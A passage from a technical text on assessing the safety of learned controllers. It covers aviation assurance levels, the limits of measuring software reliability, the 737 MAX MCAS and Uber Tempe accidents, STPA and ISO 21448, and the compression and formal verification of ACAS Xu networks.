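The incubator's top objective comes from what heat and cold do to a premature baby, so it would be the same if the manufacturer used a heated mattress instead. The thermostat's objective depends on the design. It was 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in one design and 10⁻⁵ in the other, although the infant's needs were identical. Even within the first design, the engineers could have allowed the heater 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and each of the other functions 10⁻¹⁰ without changing the total.

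The FAA makes the same distinction between aircraft-level failure conditions, which do not depend on how engineers implement the functions, and system-level failure conditions, which do. Assessors therefore carry out the first hazard assessment early and update it as the design develops.

This method does not completely separate what a system must do from how it does it. The FAA lets assessors reduce the severity of a failure condition if another system performs a similar function and would keep working, which depends on the design. An aircraft-level assessment also starts from a list of functions, which requires someone to decide what the aircraft will do. But these choices are much broader than the choice of an algorithm, so this part of the method needs no change for a learned controller. The difficulty begins when assessors use the fault tree to assign an objective to the part that contains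 the network.

### Why software gets an assurance level instead of a failure rate

Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a relay or a heating element from records of how often such parts break. Software does not break in this way. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), point out that a programming mistake is present from the first day, and in that sense a program is either correct or incorrect. The FAA similarly defines mistakes in requirements, design or implementation as "errors", which may cause failures but are not failures themselves.

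One can still speak of a failure rate for software, because the world supplies its inputs unpredictably. If a program gives a wrong answer to a fraction $p$ of its inputs and receives $K$ inputs per hour, the probability of at least one wrong answer in $t$ hours is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Ktp}$$

The obstacle is measuring a rate this small. Suppose a system runs for $n$ hours without failing. If its true failure rate is $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

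$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The developers need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years, to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even 10,000 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a century to accumulate those hours, and a change to the software could invalidate the hours already flown.

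Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by calculating how long a test would run before the first failure. For a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is more than a million years with one copy of the system on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Developers might also try to extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of the failure rates implies that each repair reduces the rate by a factor of about four. If that trend continued, a controller that reads ten inputs a second would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

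Another idea is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote, which would put an AND gate into the software. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. The statistician Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that other kinds of evidence are not enough to establish such low rates either. On their analysis, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for $t$ hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another $t$ hours without failing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

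Standards therefore require rigour instead of a numerical target. According to the FAA, engineers once found design errors by testing a system exhaustively, but this is impossible for complex systems. Developers may instead use *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors, with more of it where a malfunction would be worse. Under DO-178C, the current aviation software standard, Level D software must meet 26 objectives and Level A software 71. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also test both outcomes of every decision, and at Level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome. ISO 26262 similarly prescribes methods of work for software, while setting numerical targets for random hardware faults, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D.

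The table lists Level A beside 10⁻⁹, but the level is not a measurement of reliability. Nobody has shown by testing that a Level A process produces software that fails so rarely, and the arithmetic above explains why. The support for the levels is the long safety record of the aircraft built under them. That record is good evidence for the whole practice, including redundancy and trained crews, but it does not show how much the software level contributes.

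Some engineers think the standards should not have dropped numerical measures so completely. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He accepts that they cannot always do so, which makes quantification an unlikely objective for a standard. But British safety practice is to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and he warns that a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce them.

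The case for numerical objectives is strongest when a system acts rarely. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They set such systems aside because flight controls read ten or more inputs a second. But the FAA lets assessors of a protective system count the probability of the event it protects against. Suppose that two aircraft come onto a collision course once in 100,000 flight hours. Collisions then stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour if the adviser fails in fewer than one such encounter in 10,000. By the same 95% rule, 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure would demonstrate this, provided that the simulated encounters are representative of real ones. The allowance covers only failures to prevent a collision that was already coming. The adviser could also steer an aircraft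 into traffic it would otherwise have missed. This could happen on any flight, so that failure condition keeps the full objective.

### What a level could mean for a learned component

A learned component often has a known error rate well above zero, whereas conventional software has an unknown failure rate that its developers hope is close to zero. A network that misreads one camera image in 1,000 would score respectably on many tests. At ten images a second, though, it makes 36 mistakes an hour, which is 36 billion times the objective for catastrophic failures.

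The comparison exaggerates the danger, because most misread images do no harm. If the network misses a pedestrian in one image but detects her in the next, a tenth of a second later, the car can still brake. But errors in successive images are correlated, because whatever made the pedestrian hard to see in one image, such as low sun or an unusual coat, is probably still there in the next twenty. Engineers therefore need the rate of dangerous runs of errors. This rate is much lower than the rate per image and much harder to measure, and it depends on how the rest of the car uses the network's output.

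One response is to treat the network like a relay and enter its measured failure rate in the fault tree. This is an advantage over ordinary software, for which engineers have no number to enter. It also shows that other parts, such as a monitor, must supply most of the reliability. But unlike a relay's failure rate, which comes from relays in service, a network's comes from a test set. It applies in service only if the test images resemble what the camera will see, which is an environmental assumption. An AND gate between two networks is also doubtful if engineers trained both on similar data, because the same unusual image may cause both to fail.

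The alternative is to treat the network as software and assign it an assurance level. Developers can still review the code that runs the network, control changes to it, and confirm that the installed weights are the ones they tested. But other parts of the process lose their meaning. For example, statement coverage helps distinguish careful from careless testing of ordinary programs, but it provides almost no information here because one or two inputs can execute every statement in a typical network's code.

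Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, identify a deeper problem with applying development assurance to neural networks. Development assurance requires a correct and complete specification for each item, then proof that the item meets it. A network's expected behaviour is usually specified by a set of examples, which covers only those points. Even with a complete specification, training does not guarantee that the network will meet it, so proof may be impossible because the network deviates from the specification.

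Neural networks undermine the reasoning behind the levels. More rigour makes ordinary software safer because reviewers and testers find errors and programmers correct them. When testers find an image that a network misreads, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developers can add similar images and retrain the network, but the new weights may introduce errors elsewhere, and some errors will remain that the developers know exist but cannot list individually. A level can still record how carefully the developers worked, but it does not imply, as it does for ordinary software, that they corrected the errors they found. Regulators are deciding which levels to allow for machine learning.

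Clavière and colleagues propose leaving out the item level. They model the aircraft and the network together, calculate a set guaranteed to include every state the system could reach, and try to show that none of those states is a collision. This checks the objective at the top of the fault tree, which never depended on the design. The proof depends on how accurately the model represents the aircraft and their surroundings. It also requires engineers to describe the dangerous states mathematically, which they can do for the distance between two aircraft but not for everything a camera might see.

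## Unsafe behaviour when nothing has failed

A part can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause harm. The handbrake released when the air conditioner started because its specification rested on a false assumption, so there was no broken part to identify with a fault tree.

Official investigations describe two cases of this in detail: the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving test car. In both cases, the designers relied on a person to step in when the automation did the wrong thing.

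### The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) passed a threshold. It read that angle from a single sensor. If the pilot reversed the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

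In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing classed unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS as major, the class with an objective of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed this decision after the crashes, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* lists four assumptions behind it. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could override it with the normal controls; that they would not need exceptional skill or strength; that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column; and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In van Lamsweerde's terms they are expectations, which the machine cannot enforce.

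Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. A false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude instruments disagree. The pilots in the accidents therefore had several problems to recognise at once, not just the one tested in the simulator.

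Boeing had originally limited each MCAS command to 0.6° of stabiliser movement, out of 4.2° available in the nose-down direction. Flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more at low speed, and in 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°. The stabiliser moved at about 0.27° per second, so the longest single command grew from about two seconds to nine:

$$\frac{0.6^\circ}{0.27^\circ/\text{s}} \approx 2.2\ \text{s} \qquad\qquad \frac{2.5^\circ}{0.27^\circ/\text{s}} \approx 9.3\ \text{s}$$

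Under the old limit, a command would have ended in less than the three seconds in which Boeing assumed a pilot would respond. Using up the 4.2° would have taken seven uncorrected commands, compared with two under the new limit. This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because a degree of stabiliser has less effect at low speed.

Boeing had pilots evaluate the revised MCAS in a simulator and left its hazard class at major. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported, in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, that according to a government inspector general, Boeing did not submit documents to the FAA detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes an earlier simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds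 to respond to an unwanted MCAS command and found the result "catastrophic".

The class determined how much redundancy the design needed. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, 737s had 25 stick-shaker activations during or soon after take-off, mostly because of angle-of-attack faults. That is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundredth of the rate allowed for a major condition. One sensor was therefore enough, and Boeing was not required to have MCAS check the second sensor that every 737 MAX already carried. If the class had been catastrophic, the FAA's rule against single failures would have prohibited the design.

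On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, the crew did not fully counter the last few commands, and all 189 people aboard died. Another 157 died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March. The Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before its crash. That crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, but saved the aircraft by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

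In both accidents a sensor reading was wrong, so something had failed, but MCAS responded to the reading as Boeing had specified. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as separate safety issues. The repeated commands and the amount of movement were part of the intended design. A more reliable sensor would have made them matter less often but would not have removed them.

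### The Tempe test vehicle and the pedestrian outside a crossing

In the second case, on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop.

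The system sorted each object it detected into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Three rules mattered here. The system treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its earlier positions. And it gave pedestrians away from a crossing no assumed destination, though it could still predict that one would cross if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never did so for this woman:

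| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
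| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

The braking rules then took over. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and it could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 44 mph, or 19.8 m/s, the car would travel about 25 metres during those 1.4 seconds and slow to 14.9 m/s. It would then need another

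$$\frac{14.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 16\ \text{metres}$$

to stop. The total of 41 metres is what the car covered in about 2.1 seconds, so the system had some three and a half seconds after the first detection in which it could still have begun to brake and stopped in time.

Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required harder braking than these limits allowed. When the system detected an emergency, it did not brake for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It would then brake as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. This was impossible unless the car or the obstacle had changed course during that second, because an emergency began only once permitted braking was too weak. The system therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

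Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently on a clear road. It relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. The system also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real figure might be lower.

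The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It faulted Uber's risk assessment and its lack of measures against complacency, since people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching. Like Boeing, Uber had relied on a person to respond as its design required.

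After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can only soften a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available again. Nothing had broken, so Uber had to change what the car was meant to do rather than repair it.

### Asking when a control action is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *system-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, for accidents like these. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people and machines command which others and what information comes back. For every command, they ask when it would be unsafe for the controller to withhold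 it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Applied to the command "brake" in a car like Uber's, the questions might produce these constraints:

| Question | Unsafe case | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A person is crossing the car's path | The controller must command braking whenever a person is in the car's path or moving into it |
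| Given | The road is clear and another car is close behind | The controller must not command hard braking without an obstacle |
| Mistimed | Braking starts 20 metres from the person | The controller must start braking before the remaining distance falls to the stopping distance, 41 metres at 44 mph |
| Wrongly prolonged or cut short | The car stays stopped in a moving lane, or releases the brake with the person still in front | The controller must hold the brake until the path is clear, and then release it |

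The first constraint applies to any person, so it covers a pedestrian away from a crossing. The first two constraints can conflict. Uber's one-second delay protected against false braking, as the second constraint requires, but violated the first and third. When the constraints are listed together, someone has to decide how to satisfy them all, for instance by braking gently while the system checks whether the obstacle is real.

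The analysts then look for reasons why the controller might break each constraint. Its representation of its surroundings might be wrong, as when Uber's system treated a moving woman as stationary, or the brakes might not carry out its command. The constraints describe only the controller's behaviour at its boundary, not how it works inside. Engineers can write the same four rows for a hand-written rule and for a neural network, so at this stage STPA keeps requirement and design separate even when the design is learned.

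For MCAS, the fourth question leads directly to commands that repeat or go on too long. The right question is easy to find after an accident, though, and STPA would not have shown Boeing's analysts how slowly a confused crew would respond. STPA is better than a fault tree at finding hazards in which nothing breaks, but it takes longer and costs more. It also produces no probabilities, so it does not replace numerical safety objectives.

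The result of an STPA analysis depends on the control structure the analysts draw. Yang, Di and colleagues, who apply STPA to automated driving, call finding an appropriate structure a key challenge. Car-industry experts confirmed in interviews that STPA is also hard to use when engineers design a vehicle at several levels, as they do in the V-shaped process.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) applies an extended form of STPA to a feature that swerves or brakes to escape an imminent crash. The researchers combined STPA with the car industry's hazard analysis by mapping hazards to losses, then added a finite state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. They found that the state machine captures how a hazard develops into a loss, which neither of the other methods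 does alone, and they use the combination to generate test scenarios automatically. This should help engineers get from a hazard to a test, but the scenarios can only be as complete as the analysis behind them.

In 2025, other researchers extended STPA from a driving system's operation to its whole life cycle. For a learned component, this includes data collection and training, where many of its errors originate. Analysts may find more causes this way, but they also move into design, because a constraint on the training data does not specify behaviour at the controller's boundary.

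### Functional insufficiencies and unknown scenarios

The car industry has a separate standard for harm without a malfunction, ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). It accompanies ISO 26262 and requires the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to failures or to *functional insufficiencies*, which are limits of the intended function.

An insufficiency can be in the specification or in the performance, and Uber's system had both. Its specification did not properly account for pedestrians away from a crossing, and in operation the system kept changing its classification of a woman with a bicycle. Each insufficiency made the other worse, since the system might have predicted her path from her movement if the classification had been stable, and might have coped with the unstable classification if a rule had kept her earlier positions.

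An insufficiency may do no harm until a particular situation, which the standard calls a triggering condition, brings it out. ISO 21448 sorts situations into four groups and assigns different work to each:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Show that the system handles these situations acceptably | Improve the function or restrict where it may operate |
| Unknown | Discover these where practical | Search for these by analysis, simulation and driving |

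The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough to accept. Nobody can count the unknown hazardous situations, and finding them one at a time may be slow. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 million kilometres. Together they occur once per 100,000 kilometres, so a test fleet will meet one fairly soon, but fixing it reduces the total rate by only 0.1%. Yang and colleagues note that guaranteeing safety by driving would take billions of miles, and they propose using STPA to characterise the four groups by analysis.

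Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. It is foreseeable that a person will cross away from a marked crossing, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the anticipated risk of its system's limitations. Under ISO 21448, this situation arguably belonged among the known hazards, with the operator's attention as the protection against it. The standard would require evidence that such a protection works.

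European air traffic management has a similar practice. Its assessors ask how safe the airspace is when the system works as intended, which they call the *success approach*, and then ask what its failures add, which is the *failure approach*. The collision adviser shows why the first question matters. Suppose again that two aircraft come onto a collision course once in 100,000 flight hours, and that in 2% of these encounters the other aircraft lacks the radio equipment that the adviser needs to detect it. The adviser then gives no instruction, although it is in perfect order, and the rate of such unprotected encounters is

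$$10^{-5} \times 0.02 = 2 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

That is 200 times the objective for a catastrophic failure condition. More reliable hardware would not reduce it at all.

### What counts as a failure of a neural network

With ordinary equipment, engineers can usually tell a failure from an insufficiency. The Lion Air sensor was faulty and needed replacing, while Uber's rule about earlier positions was working but needed changing. This distinction is much harder to make with a trained network. When the network misses a pedestrian, it is using the same intact weights that detected her a second earlier, and it would miss her again if given the same image.

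One view is that the miss is a failure with a rate. A pedestrian detector's function is to detect pedestrians, so when it misses one, that function has failed, whatever state the weights are in. Functional hazard assessment supports this view because it covers the effects of losing a function or having it go wrong, regardless of the cause. The requirement is then a maximum miss rate, such as "the detector must miss a pedestrian in the car's path in no more than 1 of 10,000 encounters". Engineers can test for this and enter the result in a fault tree.

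The opposing view is that the miss is an insufficiency of the function. The network has not changed since it was installed, and if its specification consists only of examples, a wrong answer on a new image does not contradict it. Molloy and McDermid (2022) use similar language in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, describing missed objects and false detections as known limitations of machine-learning algorithms. They argue that safety-analysis methods developed for conventional systems do not fit learned perception well. On this view, engineers should look for the conditions that trigger the misses and name them in the requirement, as in "the car must detect pedestrians against a low sun, or slow down when the sun is low".

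The two requirements can give different verdicts on the same network. Suppose that testers record a million encounters, 10,000 of them in low sun, and the network misses 50 pedestrians in low sun and 50 in all other conditions:

| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 10,000 | 50 | 1 in 200 |
| All other conditions | 990,000 | 50 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

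The network meets the numerical requirement exactly, but a car that drives west every evening will miss one pedestrian in 200. A requirement that specifically covered low sun would reveal the problem.

The insufficiency view also gives better guidance on redundancy. If two copies of one network receive the same image, they will both miss the same pedestrian. A fault tree that treated their misses as independent would therefore underestimate the probability that both miss by a factor of 10,000.

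But naming conditions does not deal with every miss. If the car stops operating in low sun, 50 misses remain in the other 990,000 encounters, and engineers may find nothing that the missed pedestrians have in common. In that case, they can usefully state only how often such misses occur. ISO 21448 itself asks developers to set criteria for how much risk may remain, and in practice these are often rates. The views are therefore less opposed than they seem, because engineers can treat a miss as an insufficiency if they can identify the condition that triggers it, and otherwise as a failure with a rate.

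The choice of word still affects a project. The hazard classification in ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so a developer who calls a miss a failure must give the detector an ASIL and follow methods designed mainly for hand-written code. A developer who calls it an insufficiency uses ISO 21448, which has no such levels. Either label could serve as an excuse. Calling a miss a failure allows a good average to mask a dangerous condition, and calling it an insufficiency allows a known error rate to go without a numerical limit. A stricter requirement would apply the limit of 1 in 10,000 to every condition the engineers can name, as well as to the total. The network in the example would then fail the requirement because of low sun, but the average could still mask a condition that nobody had thought to name.

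## Learned controllers that replace a written algorithm

Engineers can disagree about whether a missed pedestrian is a failure because nobody has defined the detector's correct output for every image. Some networks avoid this problem because engineers train them to reproduce an existing algorithm, which gives an answer for every input but is too slow or too large to install. The algorithm can serve as the specification, and the network as one design that meets it. If engineers can separate requirement from design for any learned controller, they should be able to do it for this kind.

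The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the collision adviser for drones in the FAA's ACAS X family. The part researchers have studied most advises a drone to turn left or right, instead of telling a pilot to climb or descend.

### How designers compute the advisory table

The original ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes each encounter by seven variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the drone need not turn. The others are weak turns to the left or right, at 1.5° per second, and strong turns to the left or right, at 3° per second.

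The designers treat the encounter as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. They also set penalties for near collisions and for disruptive alerts. The score of action $a$ in state $s$ is the total reward the drone can expect if it takes that action now and the best actions afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

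$r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, which is negative for anything penalised, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. Dynamic programming calculates every score in the table, using the scores of later states to work out those of earlier ones.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 5 for an alert. In one state, the risk of a near collision is 2% if the drone flies straight and 0.1% if it turns. Flying straight has an expected score of −20 and turning has an expected score of −1 − 5 = −6, so the adviser issues a turn alert. If the intruder is farther away and the risks are 0.4% and 0.02%, the expected scores are −4 and −5.2, so the adviser issues no alert. With an alert penalty of 1 instead of 5, it would issue a turn alert in both states.

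The table holds five scores for each of 120 million combinations of the seven variables. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers cut the table down from a version 180 times larger. Certified aircraft computers are often old, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimate that a table under 120 megabytes would fit on these older computers.

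### Fitting networks to the table

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters, which needs only 2.4 megabytes. Training with mean squared error gave accurate scores, but the network's advice often differed from the table's because the best and second-best scores are nearly equal in many states. Where the table advised a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. The researchers then penalised the network more heavily for underestimating the best action's score or overestimating the others, which raised agreement to 90–94%.

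This network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, so its developers replaced it with 45 small ones. Each covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the other five variables and outputs five scores. Only one network has to run for any given state, and the set is slightly faster than the table.

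Because the table lists an action for every grid point, the researchers could check a network against all 120 million points. The single large network's action differed from the table's at 2.02% of them, or about 2.4 million. An assessor who treated the table as an exact specification would have to reject the network.

The researchers also tested the table and the small networks in 10 million simulated encounters. By then, they had updated the table to reduce split alerts, in which the adviser declares the drone clear of conflict too early and then has to alert again.

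| Version | Near collisions per million encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn | Encounters with a split alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 147.2 | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First set of 45 networks | 184.6 | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| After removing a sudden penalty from the training data | 156.4 | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| After also training with the in-flight adjustments | 145.1 | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. This penalty made the scores jump, and networks represent jumps poorly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the networks' output with a formula instead.

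The other cause was the loss function. It rewarded the networks for giving the best score to the same action as the table, which also widened the gap between the best score and the next. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores in flight before it chooses an action. After a strong turn, for example, it lowers the scores of weaker advisories so that the turn does not end too soon. With the wider gap, these adjustments were often too small to change the choice. The researchers fixed this by taking the adjustments into account during training.

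The table did not indicate which of its features the networks had to preserve, although it had looked like a complete specification. Which features mattered depended on how the rest of ACAS Xu used the scores, and the problem was discovered only in simulation.

Julian and colleagues conclude that the final networks outperform the table on every measure except reversed turns. This is a generous reading of the near-collision results. If every encounter counts equally, the table had 1,472 near collisions and the networks had 1,451, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simulations do support the claim that the networks are about as safe as the table in encounters like the simulated ones.

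### Proving a property for every input

Simulation can miss a rare input that produces dangerous advice. Engineers can instead try to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some range. For example, they may want it to order a turn whenever an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. With distances in feet, angles in radians, speeds in feet per second and limits chosen for illustration, this property could be written as

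$$
\left.
\begin{aligned}
1500 \le \rho \le 2000\\
-0.05 \le \theta \le 0.05\\
3.09 \le \psi \le 3.14\\
650 \le v_{\text{own}} \le 750\\
550 \le v_{\text{int}} \le 650
\end{aligned}
\right\}
\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{COC}} > \min(y_{\text{WL}}, y_{\text{WR}}, y_{\text{SL}}, y_{\text{SR}})
$$

The left side of the formula sets a range for each input: the distance $\rho$, the intruder's direction $\theta$ and relative heading $\psi$, and the two speeds. The right side constrains the scores for clear of conflict (COC) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The networks that researchers use for verification choose the option with the lowest score, so the formula requires that they never choose COC when the inputs are within those ranges.

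A solver can decide whether the property holds because each unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the kind that turns negative sums into zero. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in the box for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the box.
2. It writes the network as a set of equations, with one weighted sum for each unit.
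3. It considers whether each unit is "off" (the output is zero) or "on" (the output equals the sum). Once this is fixed for every unit, all the equations are linear, and a standard method either finds a solution or shows that there is none.
4. It avoids trying every combination, because 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Many solvers calculate the range of values each unit can take within the box, which shows that some units are always on or always off. They split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for units that remain undecided.

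A network with one input and one unit shows why splitting on whether a unit is on or off helps. Let $x$ lie between 0 and 2, let $h = \max(0, x-1)$, and let $d = 0.5 + x - 2h$ be the score for clear of conflict minus the score for a left turn. The solver must show that $d$ is always positive. If it bounds $x$ and $h$ separately, $x$ can be as low as 0 and $h$ as high as 1, which gives only $d \ge -1.5$ and is too weak to prove the property. If the unit is off, $h = 0$ and $d = 0.5 + x$, which is at least 0.5. If the unit is on, $h = x - 1$ and $d = 2.5 - x$, which is also at least 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

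Guy Katz and colleagues applied this approach to the ACAS Xu networks with Reluplex, a solver they published in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. Reluplex took seconds to check some of the ten properties they wrote and days to check others, and some runs never finished. Checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

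Solvers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 tools that still uses ACAS Xu as a test. The tools had to check four of the original properties on all 45 networks and six more on a single network each, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The strongest tools use graphics processors to calculate bounds, and they split cases as described above. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems across the contest's main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The contest also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties for that network concern small changes to the pixels of particular images and do not define what a pedestrian looks like.

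The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues found that the winner gave one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and an unfinished tool gave 955. Many tools also treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, so a network may behave differently from the analysis when two scores are almost equal. An aviation authority would therefore need evidence that the tool is reliable. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check.

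### From a proof about the network to the safety of the aircraft

A network can satisfy the property above and still let the drone collide. If the drone and the intruder fly toward each other at 700 and 600 feet per second, they close 2,000 feet in about 1.5 seconds. Even if the network commands a strong turn immediately, the drone moves only about 43 feet sideways in that time. The network should have commanded the turn earlier, but the property does not cover earlier states.

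Engineers could add properties for larger distances. But to be sure that the properties together prevented collisions, they would have to work out, for every state, which advisories still left an escape, and that would in effect be solving the collision-avoidance problem again.

The alternative is to analyse the *closed loop*, in which the controller's output moves the aircraft and the new position becomes the controller's next input. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, define its safety as

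$$x_0 \in X_0 \;\Rightarrow\; \xi(x_0, t) \notin X_u \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

$X_0$ is the set of possible starting states, $X_u$ is the set of unsafe states, and $\xi(x_0,t)$ is the state at time $t$ of a system that started at $x_0$. A system is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state from any possible starting state. This definition does not include the network's scores.

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, accept that engineers could combine a proof about a network with assumptions about its environment. They argue, however, that engineers can rarely state those assumptions in a form suited to the proof, and they prefer to verify the closed loop directly. Their method searches for a barrier, a function $B$ of the system's state that meets three conditions:

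- $B$ is zero or negative in every starting state.
- $B$ is positive in every unsafe state.
- Wherever $B$ is zero, the system's motion makes it decrease.

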